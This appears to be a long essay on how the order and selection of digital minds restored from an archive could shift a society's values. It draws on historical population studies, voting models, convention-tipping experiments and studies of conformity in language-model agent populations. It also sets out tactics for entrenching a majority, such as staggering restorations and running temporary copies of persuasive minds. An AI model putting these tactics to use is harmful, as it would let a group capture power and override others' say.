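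Parliament adopted a narrower change on 20 May 2026, opening the electoral roll to people born in the territory but not to newcomers with ten years' residence. The Constitutional Council approved the law eight days later (Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026)). Officials then added 10,519 people, some of whom voted for the first time on 28 June (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026)). Those added made up about 5% of the final roll of 192,584 (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (2026)).

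A dispute over a baseline can also prevent a vote. Spain counted about 74,000 people in Western Sahara in 1974, shortly before it gave up the colony and Morocco took over most of it. The United Nations later planned a referendum on independence and based the electorate on the Spanish census. The Polisario Front, the independence movement, wanted to stay close to that list. Morocco argued that the census had missed nomads and people who had fled Spanish rule, and proposed well over 100,000 more names. UN officials interviewed about 198,000 applicants in the 1990s and accepted about 86,000. More than 130,000 appeals followed, most of them from rejected applicants, and the referendum has never taken place.

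### Where the comparison with stored minds fails

The people in these cases could act on their own behalf. Kazakhs and Uyghurs fled across the border, Kanak protesters stopped a bill, and rejected applicants in Western Sahara filed appeals. In the United States, some people who lost out under the quotas had relatives who could vote, and Congress eventually changed the law. An archived mind cannot flee, protest or appeal, and it does not know it has been left in storage. Running minds could campaign for its restoration, but a restorer could also leave the archived mind's friends in storage.

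Excluded people also have children, so a minority that a government cannot expel may grow until the government has to notice it. Morland gives births among both Jews and Arabs as an example of demographic engineering. The number of minds in an archive stays the same however long they wait, which could make their exclusion easier to undo. Many of the people the Soviet government deported died before their nation could return, but a stored mind could come back unchanged after a century if nobody had deleted it.

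Governments have also had to work with a limited supply of people. China needed hundreds of thousands of settlers to change its border provinces, and had to recruit them, move them and find them work. A restorer with enough hardware could start the same number of instances from one snapshot. No government has ever been able to do that, so none of the historical cases can show how a society would respond.

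Finally, a baseline date in citizenship law affects only who is a citizen. Estonians who regained citizenship in 1992 under a law that used 1940 as its baseline still had the opinions of people living in 1992 and remembered the occupation. Minds restored from 1940 snapshots would lack those opinions and memories.

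## Do values follow when a population's make-up is changed?

Economists have tested whether changing who lives in a place also changes its values by comparing similar places that ended up with different people. They compared places in Czechoslovakia that differed in who stayed, places in Scandinavia that differed in who left, and places in Siberia and Central Asia that differed in who arrived. By contrast, for Polish families who had to move after the Second World War, the experience itself seems to have changed their values.

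### Who stayed: German antifascists in Czechoslovakia

Before the war, about three million ethnic Germans lived in the Sudetenland, the borderlands of Czechoslovakia. In 1945 and 1946 the Czechoslovak government expelled nearly all of them, and about two million Czechs, Slovaks and others took their place. Some 200,000 Germans stayed. About half were industrial workers and their families, whom the government needed. The rest were mainly certified antifascists, most of them Communists, Social Democrats or members of the resistance.

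In *Forced Migration, Staying Minorities, and New Societies*, Grossmann, Jurajda and Roesel (2021) used the line between the American and Soviet armies in western Czechoslovakia to isolate the influence of the antifascists. The American army stopped at this nearly straight line in May 1945, and the Soviet army occupied the other side. The study covers a part of the line that followed no older political or ethnic border. On the Soviet side, Czech officials began expelling Germans at once, often including antifascists, and the Soviet authorities recruited thousands more antifascists to build up the Communist Party in East Germany. On the American side, the army prevented expulsions until it left in December. Antifascists gained the right to stay when organised deportations began in 1946, and by then more of them remained on the American side.

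According to handwritten lists from 76 municipalities, the antifascists who remained in late 1946 equalled 6% of the 1930 German population on the American side and 3% on the Soviet side. The remaining industrial workers equalled 6% on both sides.

The researchers then compared recent election results in municipalities close to the line, allowing for gradual changes with distance from it. In 2017 the Communist Party's share of the vote was about 8 percentage points higher on the American side. The party was also more likely to have a local branch there. In a survey, people on the American side were more favourable to redistribution and a planned economy, though only 126 respondents lived close enough to the line to be included in the comparison.

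The line also crossed areas where nearly everybody was Czech, and there the Communist vote was the same on both sides. The American or Soviet occupation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The new settlers did not bring the difference with them either, since on both sides they came from places with similar support for the Communists before the war. In the election of May 1946, when Germans could not vote, the two sides voted alike.

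The effect is large for such a small group. In the places with detailed counts, the American presence allowed about 1,215 more antifascists to stay, and the Communists received about 576 more votes in 2017. Only about half of Czech residents voted, so those votes correspond to roughly 1,150 residents, or nearly one for each extra antifascist. Almost all the original antifascists must have died by 2017. Either their families passed on their politics almost intact over three generations, or some descendants abandoned the party and some neighbours joined it. Grossmann and colleagues consider both possible.

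Nobody has traced the descendants, so the link through families is an inference. Surnames give it some support, since German names are more common among Communist candidates on the American side than on the Soviet side, but equally common on both sides among other parties' candidates. The 2024 version of *Forced Migration, Staying Minorities, and New Societies* attributes the effect to German Communist elites after the war and the passing on of values among active party members. If so, both the antifascists' numbers and their positions in the ruling party mattered.

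The difference does not appear in the elections of 1990 and 1992. Grossmann and colleagues explain that the Communist government had merged many municipalities, which makes it hard to tell which side of the line a vote came from.

### Who left: emigrants from Scandinavia

Between 1850 and 1920, emigration amounted to about 38% of the population in Norway, 26% in Sweden and nearly 15% in Denmark. In *Those Who Stayed*, Knudsen (2019) tested whether the people who left were more individualist than those who stayed, on the reasoning that leaving is easier for people who depend little on family and neighbours for support and identity.

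No surveys of values exist from that time, so Knudsen used first names instead. Psychological research links unusual names to parents who want to stand out, and common names to parents who want to fit in. Names are also useful because parents choose them long before the child can decide to emigrate. Knudsen combined passenger lists for about 1.25 million emigrants with census records, and found some of the emigrants' childhood homes. Children were more likely to emigrate later if they came from homes with unusual names, nuclear families, or families with weak ties to the parents' birthplaces. This was still true after allowing for birth order and the parents' social and economic position.

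The immediate effect on those who stay is a matter of arithmetic. If a fraction e of the population leaves, and the percentage of individualists is g points higher among emigrants than in the whole population, the percentage among those who stay falls by

g × e/(1 − e).

For example, if a quarter of the population leaves and g is 20, the fall is 6.7 points. Omitting minds from a restoration has the same selection effect. In an earlier version of the study, Knudsen estimated the total fall at 3.9 points in Denmark, 10.1 in Sweden and 13.1 in Norway. Those estimates are based on the number of emigrants and their names, not on measurements of the people who stayed.

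Knudsen compared districts to find out whether the change lasted. Parents in districts that had lost more individualists gave their children more common names around 1910 and still did in 2015. Residents of these districts also gave more collectivist answers in surveys between 1981 and 2012. According to the Economic History Society's *The making of New World individualism and Old World collectivism*, the use of pronouns in writing changed in the same direction in Sweden and Norway. Individualism was rising across the West at the time, so emigration probably slowed the rise in these districts instead of reversing it.

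Emigration can also change a place for reasons unrelated to who leaves. For example, a worker who can leave for America may be able to bargain harder at home. Karadja and Prawitz (2016) present evidence that emigration led to political change in the emigrants' home country. Knudsen therefore controlled for each district's total emigration, and still found a link between how unusual the emigrants were and the district's later values.

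The number of people who leave a population is a poor predictor of how much its values change. When bad weather struck, or when a district already had many emigrants abroad, people with common names also left, so the emigrants were more like the rest of the population.

The evidence that individualists left is stronger than the evidence that their departure had lasting effects, because it covers a very large number of people. The later comparison uses about 50 modern districts, and Knudsen describes it as "more descriptive". First names are also an indirect measure of values, and they follow fashion.

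### Who arrived: deportees in Siberia and Central Asia

Stalin's wartime deportations brought more than two million people to Siberia and Central Asia. In *Diffusion of Gender Norms*, Miho, Jarotschkin and Zhuravskaya (2024) studied how the deportees affected the people already living there. Over a million of the deportees were Germans, who were traditionally Protestant and had relatively equal gender roles. The next largest group, more than 450,000 Chechens, was traditionally Muslim and had much less equal ones. Local gender norms in Siberia fell between those of the two groups, while those in Central Asia were similar to the Muslim deportees' norms or even less equal.

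Within each region, officials sent deportees wherever manual labour was needed, without regard to their culture. The deportees could not leave, but they lived outside camps, worked alongside local people and often sent their children to the same schools. Miho and colleagues compared places that had received mainly Protestants with places in the same region that had received mainly Muslims. They took the numbers of deportees from a 1951 secret-police census and people's views from a 2016 survey in five countries. They counted only respondents from the local ethnic majority, to exclude the deportees' descendants.

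Where the deportees had been Protestant, local people now have more egalitarian views about women's roles, and more women run businesses. The proportion of men who run businesses is no different, so a better local economy is an unlikely explanation. The timing also fits, because respondents' mothers had more education in these places, but only if they finished compulsory school after the deportees arrived.

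In the Price equation, a change in local families' views is a within-lineage effect, even though the arrival of new people triggered it. Most of the deportees and their descendants left once they could, which largely removed their direct effect on the population's average, but the change in local people's views remained.

Local people adopted the deportees' norms of equality more than their norms of discrimination. The deportees had more influence where the two groups had similar cultures and where a norm was easier to adopt. Their influence also grew with their number relative to the local population, up to a point. In the quarter of places where deportees were most numerous, local attitudes no longer depended on which group had come, although the proportion of women running businesses still did.

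Length of stay may partly explain the difference between the two kinds of norm. The Chechens could leave decades before most of the Germans, so local people had much longer to learn from the Germans. The Germans were also better educated, and their neighbours may have copied their schooling before adopting their views about women.

Radical newcomers can have a similar influence. Ochsner and Roesel, whom Grossmann and colleagues cite, found that the parts of Austria that took in more Nazis fleeing the Soviet army have more far-right voting today. But newcomers do not always persuade the people they join. Miho and colleagues describe earlier research on contact between groups as mixed, with some populations adopting a foreign culture and others identifying more strongly with their own.

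### What people lived through: displaced Poles

At the end of the Second World War, the Soviet Union took over Kresy, the eastern part of Poland, and Poland gained territory from Germany in the west. Poles from Kresy had to move, and most resettled in the west. In *Forced Migration and Human Capital*, Becker, Grosfeld and colleagues (2018) found that the descendants of those who had to move have on average one more year of schooling than other Poles.

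There was no such difference before the war. The postwar difference remains when the comparison covers only families from near the edge of Kresy, and when it allows for where the migrants settled. The displaced people also had the same religion and ethnicity as other Poles. Becker and colleagues therefore think selection is unlikely to explain the result. Their surveys suggest that displaced families came to care less about possessions and more about education, which nobody can take away from them. The effect has lasted for three generations.

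Families who had lost their farms may have invested in schooling because they had no land to leave their children. The survey answers count against this explanation but cannot rule it out, because years of schooling measure what people did as well as what they valued.

Without records of what these families were like before the war, an observer could easily have concluded that educated people had moved west. An observer could make the same mistake after a catastrophe among digital minds. If the restored population cares more about security than the old one did, the restorer may have favoured cautious minds, or ordinary minds may have become cautious when they learned what had happened.

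### Are studies of persistence reliable?

These studies belong to a field economists call historical persistence, in which researchers look for traces of past events in the present. Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, has argued that many of its best-known results may be statistical accidents.

Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 250 neighbouring towns provide far less information than 250 unrelated towns would. A calculation that ignores this will understate the uncertainty in its result. Conley and Kelly (2024) illustrated this in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a random "historical" value and a random "modern" value, making nearby towns similar in both. The two values were unrelated, so a test should have found a significant link about 5% of the time, but a common method found one 38% of the time.

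Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies. After they allowed for broad geographical patterns and for the similarity between neighbouring places, only two of the 30 effects remained significant at the 5% level. They stress that this does not disprove the others. History's effects might be overwhelming or trivial, they write, but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

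In *Persistence*, the economist Hans-Joachim Voth questions whether an earlier round of the criticism is valid. He accepts that researchers often attribute effects to the wrong cause or search their data until something looks significant, but he concludes that persistence is real and recommends studying how it works and when it breaks down. Voth has a stake in the dispute, since the 30 studies Conley and Kelly re-analysed include one he co-wrote on medieval pogroms and Nazi antisemitism. After their corrections, its result narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

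The two sides now share some methods. Voth and Sascha Becker, who also worked on the Polish study, have published software that tests for one severe form of the problem and corrects it (Becker, Boll and Voth 2026, *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*). But there is still no standard solution. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) finds that many common corrections are badly biased. *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) shows that the most common correction can make results look too certain if it covers too small or too large an area around each place.

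None of the four studies of population change is among the 30, so how well each would hold up is a matter of judgement. The Polish result is probably the safest, because it compares families with different histories who settled in the same places. Knudsen's finding that individualists emigrated is also fairly safe, because it compares people more than places. Her evidence of lasting change is the least secure, because it links the past and present of only a few districts.

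The Soviet study also links each place's past to its present, but a geographical accident would have to explain why women's businesses differ and men's do not, and why mothers' schooling changed only after the deportees came.

The Czech study's best safeguard against a false result is that the vote did not change along the stretch of the line where few Germans had lived. The researchers also tested false lines 25 kilometres to either side of the real one and found no effect. These checks are useful, though far fewer than the repeated simulations that Conley and Kelly recommend. Comparing the two sides of a historical line is not enough on its own. One of the 30 studies did this with a colonial boundary in Peru, and its result was not significant after the corrections. *Understanding Persistence*, an earlier analysis of 25 studies, also found that designs that seemed able to identify causes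 did no better on the whole than simple comparisons.

### When institutions matter more

The Germans who stayed in Czechoslovakia passed on their politics but not their nationality. The government banned their language from schools, offices and workplaces, and required official approval for mixed marriages. In the 1950 census only 160,000 people called themselves German, although few had emigrated since the expulsions ended. By 2001 fewer than 40,000 did. More Germans stayed on the American side of the line than on the Soviet side, but the number of people who call themselves German is no higher there today.

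Grossmann and colleagues suggest that parents responded to a state that rewarded one of their identities and suppressed the other. The political identity lasted after the rewards ended, since the Communist vote remained higher decades after the party lost power. Suppression can also fail, and they cite research on the United States after the First World War, where banning German in schools strengthened the German identity of immigrants' children.

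Institutions can change values even where the population stays much the same. After reunification, Germans who had lived under the Communist government in the east were much more likely than western Germans to favour redistribution and state support, and the difference was larger among those who had spent more years under it. Younger eastern Germans have been moving towards western views, fast enough to close the gap in one or two generations. But Communism was not the only cause, since before 1945 the east already had more Communist voters, lower church attendance and more women in paid work.

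A restorer who controls schools, employers and the police could therefore undo the effect of a fair restoration or strengthen that of a biased one. The antifascists' influence also depended on a ruling party that welcomed them. A similar number of conservative Germans, whose politics the government would have suppressed, might have had no lasting effect.

### What applies to restored minds

In the human cases, values lasted only if older people passed them on to younger ones. Suppose a change in who lives in a place shifts its average score on some value by 10 points, and each new generation keeps 70% of the difference. After three generations, about 3.4 points remain. The values of restored minds can last without being passed on, because the minds the restorer chose can still be running a century later.

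But those minds can change too. If their values kept drifting towards a common average at the noise-adjusted rate from the Dutch surveys (a correlation of about 0.83 over twelve years), only a third of the original difference would remain after 72 years. Families in the example would keep about as much after three generations. The drift might slow with age, though, as it does in humans.

Children also make assimilation easier, because a state that runs the schools can teach each generation from the start. A state could not do this with a population of restored adults. But when a mind copies itself, each copy starts with all the original's opinions, and no human parent can pass on opinions so completely.

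The Soviet deportations suggest a danger that counting the running minds would not reveal. A restorer could run many copies of a few persuasive minds for some years and then shut the copies down. Each remaining mind would then have one instance, and the population's membership would look fair. But if digital minds learn from their neighbours as people do, the remaining minds would still hold some of the copies' views.

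Minds left in an archive have less influence than people who emigrate, because a stored mind cannot write to anybody. In *Migration and Cultural Change*, Rapoport, Sardoschau and Silve (2021) argue that emigrants change their home countries by sending back the culture of their new ones. Scandinavians in America wrote home about personal freedom, which may have offset some of the effect of their leaving.

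An archive would also make selection much easier to measure. Economists have had to infer dead people's values from their names, religion and party membership, and to guess how much their descendants changed. An auditor with an unaltered archive could examine the old snapshots directly.

All this evidence comes from comparing people or places within larger societies that remained in place. Czech towns with more antifascists had the same national government and laws as the towns across the line. A restoration after a catastrophe could change the membership of the whole society at once, including the people who run its institutions, so its effect might be larger than comparisons between neighbouring towns can measure.

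## Does it matter who is restored first?

A restorer who promises to bring everybody back may still need years to do it, because machines take time to repair or build. In the meantime, the minds already running may govern themselves, and they will have to decide who is restored next.

Suppose the archive again holds 600 A minds and 400 B minds, and the surviving machines can run 100. The first wave contains 51 B minds and 49 A minds. When more machines are ready, the first wave votes on whom to run, and the B majority restores only B minds. That adds the other 349 B minds, which increases B's lead from two minds to 351. The population now has 400 B minds and 49 A minds, so 89% of it favours B.

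This can happen without anyone planning it. In the earlier example, most of the engineers favoured B, so a restorer who sensibly began with them would give B an even safer majority.

If the B minds later restore the remaining 551 A minds, A leads by 600 to 400, as it did before the catastrophe, so the order of restoration doesn't affect the final numbers. But the B minds may have governed for years by then, and they could have changed the rules. For example, with 89% of the votes, they could have used almost any procedure to adopt a constitution that only a two-thirds majority can amend. Once everybody is running, A has 60% of the votes, which is too few to repeal it.

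The B minds could also choose not to restore everybody. After restoring all of their own side, they could admit 350 more A minds and still win every vote by 400 to 399. That would leave 201 A minds in storage, the same number a restorer had to omit to give B a majority at the start, but here an elected majority would omit them by a lawful vote.

### Voting on who may vote

Economists have studied groups whose members decide who else may join. Roberts (2015) gives the European Union, trade unions and business partnerships as examples in *Dynamic voting in clubs*, first circulated in 1999. His model places everyone who might join in a fixed queue, and people further back prefer a larger club. The members vote on the club's size in every period, knowing that the new membership will vote again in the next. Roberts proves that the club always does what its middle member in the queue would choose,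 and that its size either only grows or only shrinks until it settles.

The middle member may vote against growth that they would like. Imagine a society of 100 minds whose middle member thinks 110 would be ideal. If it admits ten more, the new middle member will want more still, and the society will grow to 130 the following year and stay there. Let the loss from being the wrong size be the square of the distance from the ideal, measured in tens. Staying at 100 costs the present middle member 1 every year. Growing costs nothing in the first year and 4 in every later one. If each year matters δ times as much as the year before, the total losses are:

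- stay at 100: 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)
- admit ten: 0 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4δ/(1 − δ)

The middle member therefore prefers to admit nobody if δ is above 1/4, which is true of anyone who cares even moderately about the future. Roberts gives the reverse example, in which the middle member would like to make the club slightly smaller. He also shows that clubs don't get stuck in this way if their members are short-sighted enough, so the refusal comes from foresight, not dislike of the newcomers.

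When the members of a club split the cost of something they all use, such as a power station, each newcomer lowers the others' bills. Roberts shows that such a club may still stop growing, even though its middle member would always prefer a larger one. Where it stops depends on its initial size. A club that starts just below a stopping point grows to it and stays there, while one that starts just above it keeps growing. Two societies restored from the same archive could therefore end up with different members because one had a slightly larger first wave.

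Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) extended this reasoning to constitutions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In one of their examples, an elite with absolute power would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But that would give power to the middle class, which would then introduce democracy, the outcome the elite likes least, so the elite keeps the system it has. The 51 B minds would face the same problem if the machines had room for only ten more minds and the ten best repair engineers in storage all favoured A. Everybody would benefit from the engineers' work, but restoring them would put A ahead by 59 to 51.

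Cai and Feng model something close to this in *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*. Their organisation has a fixed number of places. One member retires in each period and the others vote on a replacement. All of them value ability, but there are two types of member, and whichever type is in the majority controls how the benefits are shared. A majority of one has reason to prefer a mediocre ally to a brilliant opponent, because admitting an opponent could end its control, while a majority of 400 to 49 can choose on merit without that risk.

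Foresight can also protect a minority. Roberts considers clubs in which every member wants fewer members, as workers might if they share a fixed surplus. Minds competing for scarce hardware could be in this position, and a majority might vote to put the rest back in storage. A majority of the remaining minds could then do the same. Roberts finds that if exclusion is only a mild loss, the club can shrink by half repeatedly before its size settles. If exclusion is bad enough, members who would survive the first cut but be excluded in the second will vote against the first. Storage with no promised date of return is presumably bad enough, so B minds who disagree with each other about other matters would have some reason not to store the 49 A minds.

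These conclusions are deduced from assumptions, some of which fit restoration poorly. Archived minds have no natural order, so a majority can restore whichever ones suit it. Real voters also disagree about many things at once, and few of them work out what a future electorate would do.

### How small a group can change a convention?

The first minds restored will also set habits that nobody votes on, such as what to call things and how to address a stranger. Whether minds restored later adopt or overturn these habits may depend on how many arrive and how determined they are.

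In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who made up 15% to 35% of the group and always used a different name.

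The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name in groups where the minority was below 25%, compared with between 72% and 100% where it was 25% to 27%. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single confederate, and only the larger one succeeded. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and their model gives a higher threshold when people remember more past rounds.

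If the 25% figure applied to the restored society, 134 determined A minds could change a convention among 400 B minds, even though they would lose every vote by a wide margin. To preserve its habits as well as its laws, a B majority would therefore have to admit far fewer A minds than the 350 it could safely outvote.

The threshold varies much more in AI systems. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with groups of 24 or 48 language-model agents, which had to agree on a letter, Q or M. Each agent remembered only its last three or five rounds. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was already using. Agents that showed no preference in their first round still came to favour one letter as they interacted,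 and a group that had settled on the other letter was easier to shift. With one model, groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact thresholds are a poor guide to current systems.

A committed minority's influence depends on its position in a network as well as its size. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed probabilities recorded from four language models. The agents had to agree on one of two words, such as "he" or "she", and each could interact only with its neighbours in a network. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had many neighbours and most had few, a committed minority placed at random typically had to make up 16% of the population to overturn a convention. This fell to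 3% when the researchers placed the minority in the best-connected positions and rose to 35% when they placed it in the least-connected ones.

Minds in a first wave would probably take many of the well-connected positions, since they would be running the power supply, the communications and the archive before anybody else woke. Passaro and colleagues found that well-connected agents tended to reach agreement earlier than others. But these positions were also the easiest ones from which to overturn a convention, so a first wave could quickly lose its advantage if it later gave a few of them to determined opponents.

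Copies may have an advantage beyond their number. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people with AI agents and asked them to describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds, with a new partner each time. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, its descriptions ended up 8% more alike than those of human-only groups, and the agents mostly adapted to the people. When agents made up a third or half, agreement was weaker than among humans alone. At 75%, agreement recovered, but the group adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, listing triangles and squares where the human-led group had seen a sitting rabbit.

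The agents were influential partly because they came from one model. They described the shape in similar ways from the start and changed their descriptions less than people did. When they made up a third of the group, they already supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions. Copies of one mind would have the same advantage, so a first wave with many copies might influence a society's vocabulary out of proportion to its numbers.

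### From names to opinions

Choosing a name for a face is very different from holding a moral value. The name is arbitrary, the players have no reason to care which one wins, and the game rewards them for matching. Somebody who thinks a policy is unjust may oppose it even when agreeing would be profitable. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment would create resistance. When they adjusted their model so that people favoured the established name, the minority needed to replace it was only slightly larger, but a bias towards a name is still much weaker than a conviction. Ashery and colleagues, whose agents agreed on letters, leave norms about gender or race for later work. Passaro and colleagues took their word pairs from a test of social stereotypes, but their agents still only had to match each other.

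*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that different social processes can produce the same behaviour in a population of AI agents, but that how stable the behaviour is depends on the process. An A mind might follow a B custom because it has come to agree with it, or because everybody expects it to. In the second case, the custom could end within days if expectations changed.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a laboratory experiment that resembles a second wave of restoration more closely than the naming games do. The group's preferences changed gradually, and members had to weigh the benefit of abandoning an old norm against the disadvantage of differing from others. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), the researchers showed that a population's measurable features can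 predict its tipping point. As A minds return, the society's preferences would shift similarly, and its old customs could survive for some time after most minds had stopped liking them.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on opinions. The researchers used groups of 50 agents, all running the same language model. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what the others thought, and asked which of two opinions it supported. When groups running the model Gemma 3 27B started evenly split on whether gender should follow self-identification or biological sex, they always moved towards self-identification. When 70% started in favour of biological sex, some groups settled on self-identification and others on biological sex. When 90% did, nearly every group settled on biological sex.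 On other questions the starting split made no difference. For example, the same model chose renewable energy over fossil fuels however few agents supported it at first.

De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula described nearly all the results, across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Applied to policies A and B, it is:

probability of choosing B = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of the group that favours B minus the share that favours A, h is the agents' own leaning towards B, and β is how strongly they conform. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If β is large and h is small, the group can settle on either opinion and stay there, even against its members' own leaning. For Gemma 3 27B, this was true of more than 60% of the opinion pairs.

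If restored minds behaved like this, the order of restoration would matter even if everybody came back and nobody changed the rules. With β = 2 and h = 0, for example, the 400 B minds and 49 A minds would settle with about 439 of the 449 in favour of B. The table shows what would happen when the other 551 A minds returned.

| How the A minds return | Favour B when they wake | Favour B after the group settles |
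|---|---|---|
| All 551 at once | 439 of 1,000 | about 21 of 1,000 |
| First 276 of them | 439 of 725 | about 710 of 725 |
| Then the other 275 | 710 of 1,000 | about 979 of 1,000 |

Splitting the A minds into two groups reverses the result, because the first group is outnumbered when it wakes and adopts B before the second group arrives. A majority could defend this timetable as a routine precaution against overloading the machines. The outcome of the first wave is less predictable, because with 51 minds against 49, B would have little better than an even chance of prevailing. The B minds would therefore have to use their majority before they lost it.

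The calculation probably exaggerates the danger. The agents had no memory of their earlier answers, so only the model's own leaning held them to an opinion. They were also identical, so none was more inclined by temperament to dissent. A restored mind would remember why it favoured A. The Dutch surveys described earlier also suggest that humans are harder to shift. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* also cites assessments that find language-model agents inconsistent and biased in simulations of societies.

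However, temporary pressure could have lasting effects on these groups. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex to a group of 50 that had favoured self-identification. The group switched, and it did not switch back after they removed the 35. On energy, even 225 agents with a fixed position had no lasting effect.

Opinions can spread because people copy what works, as well as through conformity. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated population of 512 users who choose a language model and an attitude for their AI assistants. They tend to copy choices that perform well, and occasionally try something at random. The population kept fluctuating around a favoured mixture and never became uniform. If a restored society learned like this, and only one mixture was favoured, the first wave's advantage would fade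 as people found out what worked.

Who is restored first could also determine whether the community survives long enough to restore anyone else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, simulated a community of 25 AI agents that had to work, share information and obtain enough resources each day to survive, and used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values. When they weakened benevolence in every agent, the community quickly collapsed. When they varied the share of agents with weakened benevolence, the community's survival changed abruptly at around 25%. For agents that put more weight on power, the change came at around 75%. The researchers assigned the values instead of letting them spread, so the results are evidence about how a mixture of values affects a community, not about how its members change each other's values.

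### Founders and later arrivals

The geographer Wilbur Zelinsky argued in *The Cultural Geography of the United States* (1973) that the first group to establish a lasting society on empty land, or on land whose earlier inhabitants have been driven out, shapes the area's later culture, "no matter how tiny the initial band of settlers may have been". He called this the doctrine of first effective settlement. Machines emptied by an attack would seem to be comparable to such land. But the doctrine is hard to test, because it is easy to label whichever group had the most influence as the first effective settlers.

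*The Confederate Diaspora* (Bazzi, Ferrara and colleagues, 2023) is a quantitative study of white Southerners who moved to other parts of the United States after the Civil War. It found that the places where they settled went on to have more Confederate memorials, more racial violence and more exclusion of Black residents. The effects were larger in frontier communities, which had few established institutions, than in older ones. Former slaveholders had disproportionate influence, partly because they took positions of authority. The migrants also passed their norms on to neighbours who had no Southern background.

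The frontier result supports Zelinsky, since the same kind of newcomer mattered more where less was already in place. But as is usual in comparisons between places, the migrants chose where to live, and some may have preferred places that already suited them. The result is also as much about holding office as about arriving early, so a restorer might weaken the effect by letting the first wave run things only in temporary posts.

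Arriving early is an advantage, but later arrivals can also change an established culture if there are enough of them. *The Other Great Migration* (2023), by the same researchers, studied the millions of white Southerners who moved north and west during the twentieth century, long after those regions had institutions of their own. It found that these migrants strengthened religious and racial conservatism there and helped build a national conservative movement.

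In Pennsylvania, electoral rules helped the founding group keep power after it became a minority. Quakers, who reject war, founded the colony in the 1680s. By the 1750s German and Scots-Irish settlers far outnumbered them, but Quakers still held most of the seats in the assembly, partly because Philadelphia and the three oldest counties elected 26 of its 36 members. When war reached the frontier, the colony set up a militia in 1755, and several Quakers gave up their seats the next year. The old counties kept their advantage until the Revolution.

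Unlike Pennsylvania's settlers, who had come to somebody else's colony, the A minds in the second wave would remember being the majority in their society. They would wake to find 400 B minds in charge of it, and would have good reason to ask who had decided the order of restoration.

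## Could the change become permanent?

Even if the B minds run everything, the A minds who return later can still argue, protest and vote. To keep control for good, the B minds would have to defeat every challenge from their opponents and keep their own values from changing. No human government has kept a society's values fixed for very long. Several writers think digital minds could, because they need not age and can be restored to an earlier state.

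Most of these writers are discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Much of their reasoning also applies to emulated brains. Their arguments are about what would be technically possible, and no real case exists to test them.

### What value lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines global value lock-in as a shift from a time when powerful actors might end up adopting many different values to one when they all hold values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. A lock-in that eventually ends still counts if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

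The definition of lock-in depends on what is likely, so it covers rulers who could change their society but never will. The philosopher William MacAskill treats such rulers as a central case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks that defining lock-in as a state nobody can escape would wrongly exclude them.

A restoration that puts B ahead by 501 to 499 does not make the change permanent, because A would take the lead if two B minds changed sides. Running only the 400 B minds comes closer to permanence, but they could still change their views or decide to restore the A minds. Even if the B minds never changed their views, an independent council that held the archive could still change the society's values by choosing which minds to restore.

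### How values might last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues first argue that people could store values without losing any detail. Writing preserves too little for anyone to find out what the Bible's authors would have thought about a new technology, but a restorer could start an emulated person from a snapshot and ask them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason to store whole minds. It argues that values are too complex, and too much of them is implicit, for anyone to write them down as a mathematical formula.

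A digital archive can also repair itself. If each stored copy has a 1% chance per century of getting a particular bit wrong, and the errors are independent, a program that compares three copies and goes with the majority will get that bit wrong about once in 3,400 centuries. With five copies, it will be about once in 100,000 centuries. If the copies are in different parts of the world, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

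The second step is to apply the stored values to cases nobody foresaw. An institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision and tell it only what it needs to know. Suppose the founders of a restored society allowed copying only with a council's permission, and two centuries later somebody invents a way to merge minds. The institution could start a hundred instances of a founder, explain merging to each with the arguments in a different order, and let them discuss whether the rule applies. If their answers depend on the order, the founder's values do not settle the matter. A very cautious institution could then choose a safe compromise and avoid the subject. It could even halt philosophy or technological progress so that fewer new questions come up.

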